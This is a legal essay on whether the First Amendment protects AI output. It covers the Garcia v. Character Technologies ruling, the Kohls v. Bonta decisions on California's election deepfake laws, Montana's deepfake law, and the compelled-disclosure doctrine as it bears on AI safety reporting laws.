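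*Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), in which the Court protected Americans' right to receive communist propaganda by mail even though the sender was a foreign government, supports Volokh and his co-authors. Salib answers that *Lamont* was really about forcing dissidents to identify themselves. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein thinks *Kleindienst* was really about immigration. Salib replies that in *Bridges v. Wixon* (1945), also an immigration case, the Court strongly protected a foreign union organiser who was already in the country.

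Salib's reading is possible, but his two main cases involve the border and prisons, where courts give the government unusual latitude. *Lamont* concerned ordinary people reading at home, which is much closer to using a chatbot. If the Supreme Court took up the question, the listener's side would probably have the stronger argument.

Some sceptics dispute that anyone is speaking when a model produces text. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) treats the listener argument as perhaps the most compelling one for protection, but holds that an audience cannot turn a noise into speech, just as hearing a tree fall does not make the tree a speaker. An article in Lawfare describes two other versions of the objection. One is that no human knows what a model will output as it generates it, and the other is that models lack any intent to communicate.

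Four Supreme Court justices have shown some sympathy for such doubts. *First Amendment Limits on AI Liability* (Volokh, 2024) quotes their separate opinions in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about Florida's and Texas's social media laws. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wondered whether a platform makes an expressive choice when it leaves it to an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts. Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Clarence Thomas and Neil Gorsuch, raised a similar doubt. Volokh thinks people could make the same argument about AI that writes. But the justices were discussing moderation, and their remarks do not bind lower courts.

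The dispute matters less for the election campaign described earlier, because Salib accepts that a user who adopts a model's draft makes it her own speech. Even on his account, a campaign that chooses and sends AI-written messages is speaking. At most, a state could limit what the model may propose to the campaign.

His theory is stronger when no human reads the messages. *Of Slop and Swarms*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, describes a hypothetical case in which a man tells an AI system to "take down all politicians who want to regulate AI". The system picks the targets, writes thousands of attack messages and tests which ones spread best. An alarmed legislature bans autonomous AI electioneering, and he sues. He has some claim to be the speaker because he set the goal, but he contributed nothing to any particular message.

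Salib's article also bears on the drafting of California's bills, because it lists him as a law and policy adviser to the Center for AI Safety, whose affiliated fund co-sponsored SB 1047. He wrote it out of fear that judges would hold AI safety laws to the strictest tests, so in 2024 at least one adviser close to the sponsors considered the First Amendment a serious threat to such laws. But he didn't advise lawmakers to avoid regulating deception. He named "mass personalized propaganda" as a threat that regulation should address, and he expected rules against false output to survive "with relative ease".

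### Garcia v. Character Technologies

A federal court in Florida came close to answering the question in 2025. Megan Garcia had sued the chatbot company Character Technologies after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself. She blamed his conversations with a chatbot based on *Game of Thrones*. The company asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the case, arguing that the First Amendment barred it, as it had barred similar claims against other media.

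Conway refused in May 2025. The company had compared its product to media that courts already protect, but according to Courthouse News, she wrote that the defendants "fail to articulate why words strung together by an LLM are speech". She did not rule that the output was unprotected. She said she was "not prepared" to call it speech "at this stage", and she let the company assert its users' right to receive the chatbot's words, as the Free Speech Center at Middle Tennessee State University reports. Volokh and his co-authors consider that right the strongest ground. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* (2025), on Eric Goldman's blog, finds the two rulings an odd combination, because the company was invoking listeners' rights without being a listener.

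The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE) urged an immediate appeal of the order and warned that early rulings on a new medium can become defaults for decades. FIRE's *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) objects that Conway began by presuming that the output was not expressive. TechFreedom's *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* (2026) says she ruled "in the teeth of law and logic".

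Garcia then agreed to settle with the company, its founders and Google, according to a court filing of January 7, 2026 described in Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the court dismissed the suit and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the deal or reopen the case. The order therefore remains one trial judge's provisional view, which binds no other court. Similar suits against OpenAI were still running that month, Fortune (2026) reported, so another judge may have to decide the question.

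Garcia was also an easier case for the chatbot's critics than a ban on persuasion would be. The plaintiff relied on general rules about harm from products, which apply regardless of a product's content, whereas a law against AI manipulation of voters would single out speech on one subject.

### Laws against speech that works too well

If a court treats a model's output as protected speech, a ban on AI persuasion is almost by definition content-based. The state would then have to explain why it objects to persuasion, and the Supreme Court has already rejected the obvious explanation, that the speech might persuade people.

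In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Court struck down a Vermont law on drug marketing by six votes to three. Pharmacies sold records of what each doctor prescribed, and drug companies' sales representatives used them to tailor their pitches. Vermont prohibited selling or using the records for marketing without the doctor's consent, though it allowed other uses, such as research. The state argued that the pitches were influential enough to push doctors towards expensive brand-name drugs. Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote for the majority that a state may not silence speech or burden the speaker because it finds the speech too persuasive.

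Vermont was worried about one-to-one messages built on personal data, which is much of what people fear from chatbots in elections. A state lawyer could still distinguish the case in two ways. The listeners were doctors, whom Kennedy considered sophisticated buyers, while a chatbot may be talking to a lonely teenager. Vermont also did not claim that the pitches were false. Neither point helps a state that wants to stop AI from persuading adult voters with accurate arguments, however effective they are.

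The First Amendment gives lies some protection, though less than other speech. Xavier Alvarez, a member of a California water board, falsely claimed at a public meeting to hold the Medal of Honor, and federal prosecutors charged him under a law against such claims. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court held the law unconstitutional, again by six to three. Four justices said the First Amendment has no general exception for false statements. They thought the government could protect the medal's honour by other means, such as a public database of recipients.

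Justice Stephen Breyer, joined by Elena Kagan, agreed with the result but applied a more lenient test. He suggested that a narrower law, aimed at lies that cause specific harm, might survive. A state might therefore be able to defend a law against deliberate AI falsehoods that do measurable damage. But Breyer warned that in politics a lie is more likely to change what people do, and that a prosecution could itself swing an election or censor a candidate.

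The weak point of *Alvarez* as applied to AI is its reliance on more speech as the remedy for lies. Alvarez lied in public, where a journalist could check his claim. If a model tells each of a million voters a different lie in a private conversation, rival campaigns and journalists may never see the lies and so cannot answer them. This is probably a state's best argument for banning false political output. A challenger would reply that the state could first require companies to label automated messages or keep copies of them.

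Salib would avoid the problem. He thinks the law protects falsehoods because speakers might otherwise keep quiet about valuable things for fear of making a mistake. A model has no constitutional right to be free of that fear, so he sees little reason to protect its falsehoods.

### What the exceptions reach

A state does not need to show that AI output in general is unprotected if the output it restricts falls within an established exception to the First Amendment. *AI Speech Is Protected but Not Immune from Liability*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, lists incitement, true threats and obscenity among the kinds of chatbot output that the First Amendment does not protect. The exceptions for fraud, defamation and misleading advertising are more relevant to manipulation.

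| What the model does | Exception | Would it apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Invents an investment fund and takes people's money | Fraud | Yes, if the state can show a knowing lie by somebody responsible |
| Makes false health claims to sell a sponsor's pills | Misleading advertising | Yes |
| Falsely says a named candidate is a convicted embezzler | Defamation | Only if the developer knew or was reckless, which is easier to show after a complaint |
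| Urges an angry crowd to storm a polling station now | Incitement | Perhaps, but intent is hard to prove |
| Tells voters a false story about immigration or the economy | None | No |
| Wins a user's trust over months, then steers her vote with true facts | None | No |

Under *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), a state may punish advocacy as incitement only if the speaker aims to produce imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed. A developer almost never aims to cause lawless action, and slow persuasion doesn't produce it imminently. Salib, who wants more regulation, thinks a state could rarely meet this test for AI output.

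The exception for misleading advertising is broader but applies only to commercial speech. Volokh and his co-authors accept that a model built into a personalised advertising system might be producing commercial speech, but they see no reason to apply the advertising rules to other output. A state could therefore restrict a chatbot's lies about a vitamin it is selling, but not its lies about a tax proposal. However, the Supreme Court remarked in *Minnesota Voters Alliance v. Mansky* (2018) that states may prohibit messages meant to mislead people about how to vote, such as those giving a false polling date.

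Most exceptions also depend on what somebody knew or intended, and that test is hard to apply to a model's output. Volokh suggests that a company could have the knowledge defamation law requires if it learns that its model keeps repeating a particular falsehood about someone and does nothing reasonable to stop it. That approach works for one false statement about one person, but it fits poorly when a model invents a new claim for each listener, since no complaint could alert the company to the next one.

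The exceptions cover theft by false pretense, one of the risks SB 53 lists, but it is unclear whether they cover another, expert-level help with weapons. Volokh calls the protection of accurate information that criminals can use "a difficult and unresolved question". SB 53 still lists such help first, so constitutional doubt alone did not keep a risk off the list.

### Listeners who cannot easily leave

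A defender of a ban might focus on the audience rather than the message. She could argue that people who depend on a chatbot for company are not free to weigh its arguments, and that the state may protect them as it protects a captive audience (listeners who cannot reasonably avoid a message).

California made this argument about employers and lost. Senate Bill 399, which took effect in January 2025, made it illegal to punish workers for refusing to attend meetings about the employer's opinions on religion or politics, including its opinions on unions. The penalty was $500 per employee for each violation. The California Chamber of Commerce, which later led the opposition to SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, sued with two other business groups.

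In *California Chamber of Commerce v. Bonta*, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California blocked the law on September 30, 2025, and the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit affirmed on October 29, 2026. The state had argued that the law regulated how employers treat workers, not what they say. The appeals judges disagreed because, as The National Law Review explains, determining whether an employer had broken the law required looking at what was said in the meeting. They also rejected the workers' economic dependence as a justification, noting that no federal appeals court had used that theory to uphold a content-based limit on private speech in a private setting. Courts have accepted the protection of captive audiences only in governmental settings such as public schools, according to The Legal 500's *Ninth Circuit Holds That California's Captive-Audience Ban Violates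 The First Amendment* (2026).

SB 399 let workers walk out but did not stop employers from speaking. A ban on persuasive AI output would burden speech more, and the listeners it protects can close the app, so the ruling weighs against such a ban anywhere in the Ninth Circuit. However, the ruling would not bind a court in New York, and it is a preliminary finding that the challengers are likely to win. Employers are also clearly speakers, and they gave their opinions openly. A state could argue that a chatbot that feigns affection to influence someone is different.

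The Supreme Court came closer to that situation in *Chiles v. Salazar*, decided on March 31, 2026. Kaley Chiles, a Christian counsellor, challenged Colorado's ban on talk therapy that tries to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity. The Court ruled for Chiles by eight votes to one, even though therapy is private and personal, the listeners were children, and Colorado considered the practice harmful. According to Syracuse Law Review's *The First Amendment in Therapy*, the majority saw viewpoint discrimination because counsellors could affirm a client's identity but not help change it, and it rejected the argument that the state was only regulating professional conduct. Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Chiles v. Salazar* (2026) summarises the holding as requiring the lower courts to apply strict scrutiny, which they had not done.

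A state that defined AI manipulation as a defective service would face the same answer if the service consisted of talk. Gorsuch's majority opinion called the question "a narrow one". *What SCOTUS Ruled About Conversion Therapy in Chiles v. Salazar* (Mauler and Osorio, 2026) takes that phrase as a sign of how limited the ruling is. Kagan and Sonia Sotomayor wrote separately that a more neutral law might be harder to judge, according to Bloomberg Government's *Liberal Bloc Splits in Supreme Court's Conversion Therapy Ruling* (2026). Chiles was also a human being with rights of her own, and Gorsuch had joined Alito in expressing doubts about AI two years earlier.

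These rulings cannot have shaped the two AI laws. The district court blocked SB 399 the day after Newsom signed SB 53, and the Supreme Court decided *Chiles* four days after Hochul signed the final RAISE Act. The history of SB 399 counts a little against the free-speech explanation. In 2024, while Wiener was steering SB 1047 through the legislature, legislators also passed SB 399, a law on employers' political persuasion, and several laws on election deepfakes. They were evidently willing to take constitutional risks over speech when they cared enough about the subject.

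### How high the bar is

Courts would almost certainly strike down a ban on honest political persuasion by AI. *Sorrell* rules out the main reason for such a ban, no exception applies, and even Salib advises lawmakers to police factual accuracy and not "orthodoxy of opinion". Courts would probably strike down a ban on false political output too, though a judge who followed Breyer or Salib might uphold a narrow one. Bans on AI fraud and misleading advertising would mostly survive, but existing laws already cover much of that conduct.

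A rule that applied regardless of the message would do better in court, such as a limit on how many automated messages one system may send to one person in a day. Courts usually apply intermediate scrutiny to such rules, which requires a substantial interest and reasonable tailoring but not the least restrictive means. Yet if the output is protected speech, the state could not defend the limit as a way to stop machines from drowning out people, because, as Salib notes, the government may not regulate to equalise how much different speakers say.

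Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act bans any model output. A developer whose model writes propaganda breaks neither law, and neither would a developer whose model explained how to make a nerve agent, provided the company had followed its published framework and made the required reports. SB 1047 and New York's first text, however, included bans on release. If either bill had listed persuasion, with a suitable threshold, the state could have kept a highly persuasive model off the market, and the developer could have raised every argument above. Anyone drafting in 2024 thus had a sound constitutional reason to leave persuasion out, whether or not they thought of it. By September 2025 Wiener had dropped the release ban, which removed most of that reason, but the list still omitted persuasion. A court would have judged its inclusion under the rules on compelled disclosure.

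## The rulings on election deepfake laws

A federal judge has ruled against two of the election deepfake laws that California passed in 2024, Assembly Bill 2839 (AB 2839) and Assembly Bill 2655 (AB 2655). Newsom signed both on September 17, 2024, and the rulings came within a year.

Only AB 2839 fell on free-speech grounds. The judge ruled against AB 2655 because it conflicted with Section 230, a federal statute that Congress could amend. The rulings therefore only partly support what looks like the simplest explanation for the absence of persuasion from SB 53, that the First Amendment stopped California's attempt to regulate deceptive political AI.

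### The Harris parody and the two laws

Christopher Kohls makes political videos under the name "Mr. Reagan". On July 26, 2024, he posted a mock campaign ad, with "parody" in its title, in which an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire". Elon Musk shared it on X the same day, and his post drew more than 100 million views. Two days later, Newsom wrote on X that manipulating a voice in an ad like that one should be illegal.

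Kohls sued the day Newsom signed the bills. X, the video platform Rumble, the satirical website The Babylon Bee and Kelly Chang Rickert, who posts political humour, later challenged the laws too. The court combined the cases as *Kohls v. Bonta*, with California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, as the named defendant.

Senior Judge John Mendez, who heard the case, wrote that the legislature had enacted AB 2839 in response to Kohls's videos and other deepfakes. The video can't have prompted AB 2655, at least, because an Assembly committee analysed that bill in April 2024, before the video appeared, according to X Corp.'s *Answering Brief of Plaintiff-Appellee X Corp* (2026). But after Newsom announced on X that he had just signed a bill to make such videos illegal, people came to associate California's deepfake policy with a joke about a politician from his own party.

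Both laws covered "materially deceptive content", which roughly meant digitally created or altered audio or video that a reasonable person would mistake for an authentic record. AB 2839 covered a fake of a candidate if it showed the candidate doing or saying something they hadn't and was reasonably likely to harm their reputation or electoral prospects. It covered fakes of officials or voting equipment if they were reasonably likely to falsely undermine confidence in a result. The ban began 120 days before an election and, for some content, lasted until 60 days after it.

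| | AB 2839 | AB 2655 |
|---|---|---|
| Whom it bound | Anyone who knowingly and maliciously distributed the content | Online platforms with at least 1 million users in California |
| Main duty | Do not distribute the content | Answer a user's report within 36 hours; remove or label the content within 72 |
| Who could sue | The government and anyone who received the content | Candidates, officials and government lawyers |
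| Remedy | Damages and court orders | Court orders |
| Satire | Allowed with a label | Exempt |
| Why it failed | Free speech and vagueness | Section 230 |

Neither law covered chatbots that persuade voters with written arguments, so the election campaign described earlier would have broken either law only if it also used forged audio or video. Forgery should be easier for a state to ban, because officials have to judge only whether the candidate said the words, not whether an argument is fair. If a ban on forgeries fails in court, a ban on persuasive text would probably fail too.

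### AB 2839 and the First Amendment

On October 2, 2024, Judge Mendez of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California blocked most of AB 2839 in the *Order Granting Plaintiff's Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2024). A preliminary injunction stops the government from enforcing a law while the case continues.

California's main defence relied on *United States v. Alvarez*, in which the Supreme Court protected a false claim to a medal but left room to punish lies that cause a legally recognised harm. The state argued that AB 2839 covered only knowing falsehoods and that damage to election integrity was such a harm. Mendez thought *Alvarez* had left room only for harms that the law already covers, such as invasion of privacy or impersonating an officer. He also rejected a comparison with defamation, because AB 2839 required no actual harm and protected a candidate's "electoral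 prospects" as well as reputation. He suggested that even AI-generated estimates of turnout might count as undermining confidence in an election result.

Mendez then argued that the First Amendment protects even deliberate lies about the government, citing *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964). This is the weakest step in the order. *Sullivan* bars the government from punishing criticism of itself, but it also lets an official collect damages for a deliberate lie that harms his reputation. Fakes of named candidates, the main target of AB 2839, look more like that kind of lie. But the order doesn't depend on this argument, because Mendez had a sounder reason for blocking the law.

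Mendez applied strict scrutiny because AB 2839 regulated speech based on its subject. Under that test, the state had to use the least restrictive means of protecting elections. He called the law "a hammer instead of a scalpel" and thought the state had less restrictive options. Rivals could answer a fake, and the people it depicted could already sue for defamation, invasion of privacy or copyright infringement.

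The labelling requirement for satire also failed. AB 2839 let parodists post their work if a notice stayed on screen throughout, in type at least as large as the largest other text. On Kohls's video, the notice would have filled the frame. Mendez treated the requirement as compelled speech that would drown out the joke, though he wrote that a narrower labelling rule could be constitutional. He left in force only the requirement that audio-only content carry a spoken notice at the beginning, at the end and every two minutes in between. Bonta did not appeal, according to Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), a page kept by Kohls's lawyers.

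Mendez gave his final decision on AB 2839 on August 29, 2025, in the *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025) of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California. He now also objected that the law discriminated by viewpoint. It punished fakes that harmed a candidate or weakened trust in an election result, but not fakes that flattered a candidate or strengthened that trust. It also favoured some speakers, since candidates could post labelled fakes of themselves and broadcasters faced lighter penalties.

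A drafter can remove that defect by covering flattering fakes too, but this makes the law broader. The legislature presumably included the harm requirement to limit the law to fakes that matter and to bring it closer to defamation, but the requirement also made the law one-sided. Any law against harmful political manipulation will have the same problem, because "harmful" usually means harmful to somebody in particular.

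Although Mendez ruled against California, he found that political deepfakes endanger elections and that the state has a compelling interest in addressing them. He mentioned the robocalls that imitated Biden before New Hampshire's 2024 primary, and he accepted research indicating that deepfakes can change whether and how people vote.

Mendez held that California hadn't shown that milder methods would fail. The state's expert said that deepfakes stick in people's minds and spread too fast for governments to counter them. The challengers' expert replied that Community Notes, a feature of X that lets users add corrections to posts, and Grok, a chatbot, were already countering them at scale. The burden of proof was on the state, so an unresolved dispute between experts was enough for Kohls to win. The order doesn't discuss a limit of the challengers' evidence, which is that users can't attach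 a note to a phone call, the medium through which the fake Biden reached voters.

Mendez also suggested narrower laws that might be constitutional. California could punish false speech that causes voter interference, coercion or intimidation. It could prohibit demonstrably false statements about when, where or how to vote. Or it could allow lawsuits only from candidates who had suffered actual harm, instead of from everyone who saw the video. Drawing on the challengers' arguments, he added that the state could pay for public education about AI or set up committees on deceptive election content.

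His other ground was vagueness, which falls under the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of due process. A law is too vague if people can't tell what it prohibits. A fake video of a candidate calling for open borders might please her supporters and put off other voters, so nobody could say whether it was likely to harm her prospects. At the hearing in August 2025, the state's lawyer would not say whether the Harris parody broke the law, though Newsom had been sure a year earlier that it did.

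### AB 2655 and Section 230

Mendez announced his decision on AB 2655 from the bench on August 5, 2025, concluding that no part of the law "can be salvaged", according to Courthouse News. In his formal judgment of August 20, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order and Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction as to AB 2655* (2025), he declared that Section 230, a federal law, preempts (overrides) the state law as applied to X and Rumble. He expressly left their free-speech claims undecided.

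Section 230 forbids treating an online service as the publisher of what somebody else posts, and it overrides inconsistent state laws. According to X's brief, which quotes the bench ruling at length, Mendez reasoned that deciding whether to take down a post is what publishers do, so a law that makes a platform liable for leaving a post up treats the platform as its publisher. He compared adding a label to editing, which publishers also do. He struck down the reporting system because it existed to serve the removal and labelling rules.

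He also relied on another clause of Section 230, which protects services that give users the technical means to restrict objectionable material. He thought a platform that built a reporting tool should not face a lawsuit just because the state found the tool inadequate. This seems less convincing than his reasoning on removal. Congress gave immunity to companies that offer such tools, but that does not by itself mean a state may not require one.

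In its appeal, California makes three arguments, which X's lawyers set out in order to rebut:

- AB 2655 leaves platforms no editorial discretion, so it doesn't treat them as publishers. X answers that taking away a platform's discretion over users' posts is exactly what Section 230 prevents.
- The law doesn't make platforms search for deepfakes, only respond to reports. X answers that monitoring is just one of the publishing activities that Section 230 protects, and that the law also requires platforms to find and remove copies of content they have already taken down.
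- The platforms' duty is simply to follow the law. X answers that every statute creates a duty of that kind, so the argument would leave Section 230 with no effect on statutes.

X has the stronger argument on removal. The question is closer for labels, because a platform that adds a label publishes its own statement beside the user's post, and a duty to add one arguably doesn't make the platform answerable for what the user said.

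X's brief also shows how hard the law would have been to apply. X's users publish about 170 billion posts a year, and at least 866 people would count as candidates in the 2026 elections. A platform could be sued for leaving up a forbidden fake but would face no penalty for removing lawful satire, so the safest course was to remove too much. The brief mentions a clip of JD Vance that Harris's campaign posted. Vance had said that the charge of being anti-union sometimes fitted Republicans, "but not me and not Donald Trump", and the campaign cut the clip just before those words. Every word in the clip was genuine. It is unclear whether AB 2655 would have covered it, but many people would call it manipulation, and a definition based on forgery handles it badly.

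Legislators passed AB 2655 knowing that it was legally risky. According to X's brief, the Senate Judiciary Committee expected a challenge under Section 230 and described the law as creating potential liability for platforms that failed to block users' posts.

### The appeal

Seven days after the judgment on AB 2655, California agreed not to enforce the law against any provider of an interactive computer service, a category that includes Facebook, Instagram and YouTube. This suspends the law for every large platform, not only the two that won. The agreement, in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Stipulation and Order Regarding AB 2655 Enforcement* (2025), ends if an appeals court sets the judgment aside.

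The state appealed on September 19, 2025. MediaPost's *Musk, Rumble And Others Battle California AG Over Deep Fake Law* reports that Bonta asked the Ninth Circuit in January 2026 to reinstate AB 2655. The challengers replied in March. Kohls's lawyers list the case as open and the March briefs as its latest filings.

The appeal seems to concern only AB 2655. According to X's brief, the state told the court that the dispute is "solely" about whether that law treats platforms as publishers. If so, the free-speech ruling on AB 2839 stands without review by a higher court. It is one trial judge's decision, which other judges may follow but don't have to.

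The Ninth Circuit could still rule on the First Amendment in the AB 2655 case. Kohls's lawyers say the challengers argued in March that AB 2655 also violates the First Amendment, and X supports affirming the judgment on that ground if the court wants to consider it. If the judges disagree with Mendez about Section 230 and decline to decide the free speech question themselves, the constitutional claims he set aside would probably go back to him. His reasoning about AB 2839 suggests how he would decide them, since the two laws define deceptive content in almost the same words.

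### Montana's law on campaign deepfakes

Kohls's lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute have made the same argument in other states. On September 27, 2024, Kohls and Minnesota state representative Mary Franson sued over Minnesota's deepfake law in *Kohls v. Ellison*. In 2026 the institute represented former Montana legislator Dan Bartel and his political committee, Accountability in State Government, in the case that led to the most recent of these rulings.

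Montana's Senate Bill 25, which the legislature passed in 2025, was milder than AB 2839. It banned deepfakes of candidates and parties in campaign advertising during the 60 days before voting starts unless they carried a clear notice that AI had significantly edited the content. In KTVQ's *Montana law restricting AI-generated political content heard in federal court*, Janet Ellis, the state senator who sponsored the bill, defended it by saying that it doesn't stop anyone from publishing a deepfake but "just requires disclosure".

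Bartel's committee had sent voters mailers with altered photographs of Republican primary candidates holding pride flags. Three of the candidates complained to the state's Commissioner of Political Practices, Chris Gallus, and Bartel sued while the complaints were pending. Gallus then concluded that the mailers were satire, which the law exempts, but Bartel continued the suit because he wanted to send more. The court file includes an unsent mailer depicting a Democratic legislator, Mary Ann Dunwell, as a pickpocket taking a cowboy's wallet (Lutey, 2026, *Federal Judge Blocks Montana's AI Campaign Ad Law*). Judge Susan Watters agreed that Bartel had reason to fear enforcement, since Gallus had sent him a warning letter and the state had not ruled out enforcing the law against him.

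On September 16, 2026, Watters granted a preliminary injunction, mainly because of viewpoint discrimination. Montana's law defined a deepfake partly by the maker's intent to "injure the reputation" of a candidate or party. Watters wrote that the law treated equally deceptive media differently depending on whether someone had "weaponized" it "to damage or deployed to elevate a candidate". Reuters quoted the passage, and PJ Media, a conservative opinion site, reproduced it.

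The state had a reasonable answer, since its definition also covered content meant to "otherwise deceive a voter", which includes flattering fakes as well as hostile ones. But the legislature had still written a separate standard for damage to reputation, so a hostile fake could break the law in a way that a flattering one could not. Yellowstone Public Radio's *Judge rules against enforcing AI labeling in political mailer lawsuit* (2026) reports that Watters also counted Montana's exceptions for satire and parody as a reason to doubt the law. Because Mendez criticised California for failing to protect parody properly, drafters are in an awkward position.

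Watters's injunction protects only Bartel and his committee. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Supreme Court held that federal trial judges generally lack the power to block a policy for everyone, and Watters applied that limit, according to the Idaho State Journal's *Federal judge says AI deepfake election law violates First Amendment*. Any other group that sent unlabelled deepfakes to Montana's voters this autumn would still risk prosecution. The attorney general's office told Yellowstone Public Radio that it was reviewing the ruling before deciding what to do next.

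### What remains of the deepfake laws

PJ Media counts more than 30 states with laws on political deepfakes. Many of these laws could remain in force for years, even if they share the defects that Mendez and Watters found, because a successful challenge now protects only the people who bring it. Mendez's final order on AB 2839, for example, protects only Kohls, the Babylon Bee and Rickert. California could in theory still enforce the law against another satirist, though she could cite Mendez's opinion in her defense.

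Surviving because nobody has sued is different from surviving a judge's examination. Neither Mendez nor Watters upheld a restriction on political deepfakes, but their reasoning separates the laws that have a good chance from those that don't:

| Kind of law | Prospects under these rulings |
|---|---|
| Ban on fakes that harm a candidate or weaken trust in elections | Poor: discriminates by viewpoint |
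| Ban on all fake recordings of candidates | Poor: avoids the viewpoint problem, but strict scrutiny still applies |
| Duty on platforms to remove or label users' fakes | Poor while Section 230 stands in its present form |
| Label on satire | Poor, especially if it obscures the work |
| Label on all deceptive campaign advertising, flattering or hostile | Uncertain |
| Ban on false information about when, where or how to vote | Good |
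| Defamation claim by a candidate whom a fake has harmed | Good; existing law already allows it |

Courts have become less receptive to labelling rules since 2024. In his first order, Mendez thought a narrow labelling rule could be constitutional, and he left the spoken notice for audio in place. He struck that down too in his second order, holding that a mandatory notice on non-commercial speech triggers strict scrutiny. He also rejected the state's comparison with campaign-finance disclosures, which courts judge more leniently. Watters then blocked the Montana law even though it allowed any deepfake with a notice attached. Bartel's lawyer, Matthew Monforton, told Lutey that such notices are meant to make AI not worth using for a candidate. He may be right about some legislators, but most voters would probably rather know that a recording is fake.

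### From deepfakes to safety reports

If California or New York prohibited frontier models from producing deceptive political content, the reasoning in *Kohls* would apply almost directly. The state would be restricting speech because of its subject, and a judge would ask why defamation law, fact-checking and rules on false voting information weren't enough.

Most of what troubled Mendez about AB 2839 was the burden on people like Kohls. SB 53 and the RAISE Act rely on disclosure, so adding large-scale deception of voters to the definition of catastrophic risk would not create that burden. Kohls could still post whatever he liked without a notice across the screen, and no stranger could sue him or the developer over it.

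The August 2025 order would even help a state defend such an item. Mendez accepted that protecting elections from deepfakes is a compelling interest, but he faulted California for resorting to censorship without first trying milder methods. Requiring a company to tell the public what its model can do is one such method, and it would give useful information to the fact-checkers and educators he wanted the state to rely on.

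Section 230 would matter little because it protects a service from liability for what other people post, and a developer's safety report is the developer's own document. The model's output probably doesn't count as other people's content either, because the statute defines the provider of information as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating it. The answer may be different for a platform that only hosts what its users made with a model.

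Two of the objections, vagueness and viewpoint discrimination, would still apply to the wording of the new item. If lawmakers copied AB 2839's phrases into SB 53, a company facing a penalty of up to $1 million would have to guess which effects on an election were "reasonably likely". Lawmakers could avoid this with a measurable threshold, such as the average change in opinion that a model produces in a controlled experiment. To avoid viewpoint discrimination, the item would have to cover persuasion in every direction, including messages that raise trust in elections or help a sitting governor.

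Anyone who studied Mendez's first order while drafting SB 53 would have learned that bans on deceptive content and requirements for oversized labels fail in court. The order is a good reason to leave such rules out of the bill, but a much weaker reason to leave persuasion off a list of subjects that companies must assess and report. A cautious drafter might have avoided persuasion altogether after seeing the state lose, but the order did not require that.

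One sentence in the August 2025 order bears on reporting laws. To justify applying strict scrutiny to California's labels, Mendez quoted the Ninth Circuit's 2024 decision in favor of X on California's reporting law for social media companies, under which even a pure "transparency" measure faces that test "if it compels non-commercial speech". If SB 53 included a persuasion item, a developer challenging it would rely far more on that decision than on Mendez's analysis of deepfakes, and the outcome would depend heavily on whether a safety report counts as commercial speech.

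## When a state makes developers report on a risk

Judge Mendez took the rule he applied to California's deepfake labels from a case about required reports. SB 53 and the RAISE Act also require reports, so a court ruling on a requirement to report on persuasion would start from the law of compelled disclosure. California has recently lost two compelled-disclosure cases and is so far winning a third.

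The judge would first choose between strict scrutiny, *Zauderer* review and the intermediate scrutiny that normally applies to other commercial speech. That choice usually decides the case, but a safety report on an AI model does not fit any of the three standards well.

### Zauderer review after NIFLA

The lenient test comes from a 1985 Supreme Court case about an advertisement by Philip Zauderer, an Ohio lawyer. He offered to represent women injured by the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device, and promised that clients who lost would owe no legal fees. He did not mention that they might still owe court costs. Ohio disciplined him, and the Court upheld the discipline for that omission. It reasoned that a business has little constitutional interest in withholding facts about its own terms, so a state may require it to disclose them if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception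 and not unduly burdensome. Many courts now accept other purposes too, such as public health.

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California, explained in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) that it treats *Zauderer* as an exception within the rules on commercial speech. The state must therefore show that the speech it compels is commercial before it can use the *Zauderer* test. Commercial speech usually means speech that does no more than propose a transaction. In close cases judges also follow *Bolger v. Youngs Drug Products* (1983) and ask whether the speech is an advertisement, whether it refers to a particular product and whether the speaker has an economic motive. No single answer is decisive. The state must then show that the disclosure is "purely factual and uncontroversial".

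In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court made the second step harder. California had ordered licensed pregnancy centres, many of them run by opponents of abortion, to post a notice saying that the state offered free or low-cost services, including abortion. The Court ruled against the law by five votes to four. Justice Thomas wrote for the majority that *Zauderer* did not apply, because the notice described the state's services rather than the centres' own and because abortion is controversial. A second notice, requiring unlicensed centres to disclose that they were unlicensed, failed even under *Zauderer* because California had not justified the burden. Thomas added that he was not questioning health and safety warnings that courts had long allowed.

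*NIFLA* left some doubt about whether the statement or its subject has to be uncontroversial. A year later, the Ninth Circuit upheld a Berkeley ordinance that made phone shops tell customers about limits on radio-wave exposure. It held that a true statement does not become controversial just because it is "tied in some way to a controversial issue". A state defending reports on persuasion would rely heavily on that holding. It might not always be able to rely on *Zauderer*, though. The American Enterprise Institute (AEI) notes that Justice Thomas has more recently written that the Court "should reconsider *Zauderer*".

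### X Corp. and the reports on hate speech

The law that X challenged, Assembly Bill 587 (AB 587), dates from September 2022 and applied to social media companies with annual revenue of at least $100 million. It required them to post their terms of service, a requirement X did not contest on appeal, and to send the attorney general a report twice a year. The report had to state whether the company's terms defined hate speech or racism, extremism or radicalization, disinformation or misinformation, harassment, and foreign political interference. (The legislature later added the distribution of controlled substances.) It also had to include any definitions, the company's policies on each category, and the number of posts the company had flagged, removed or made less visible. A company that left out or misstated required information faced a penalty of up to $15,000 per violation per day.

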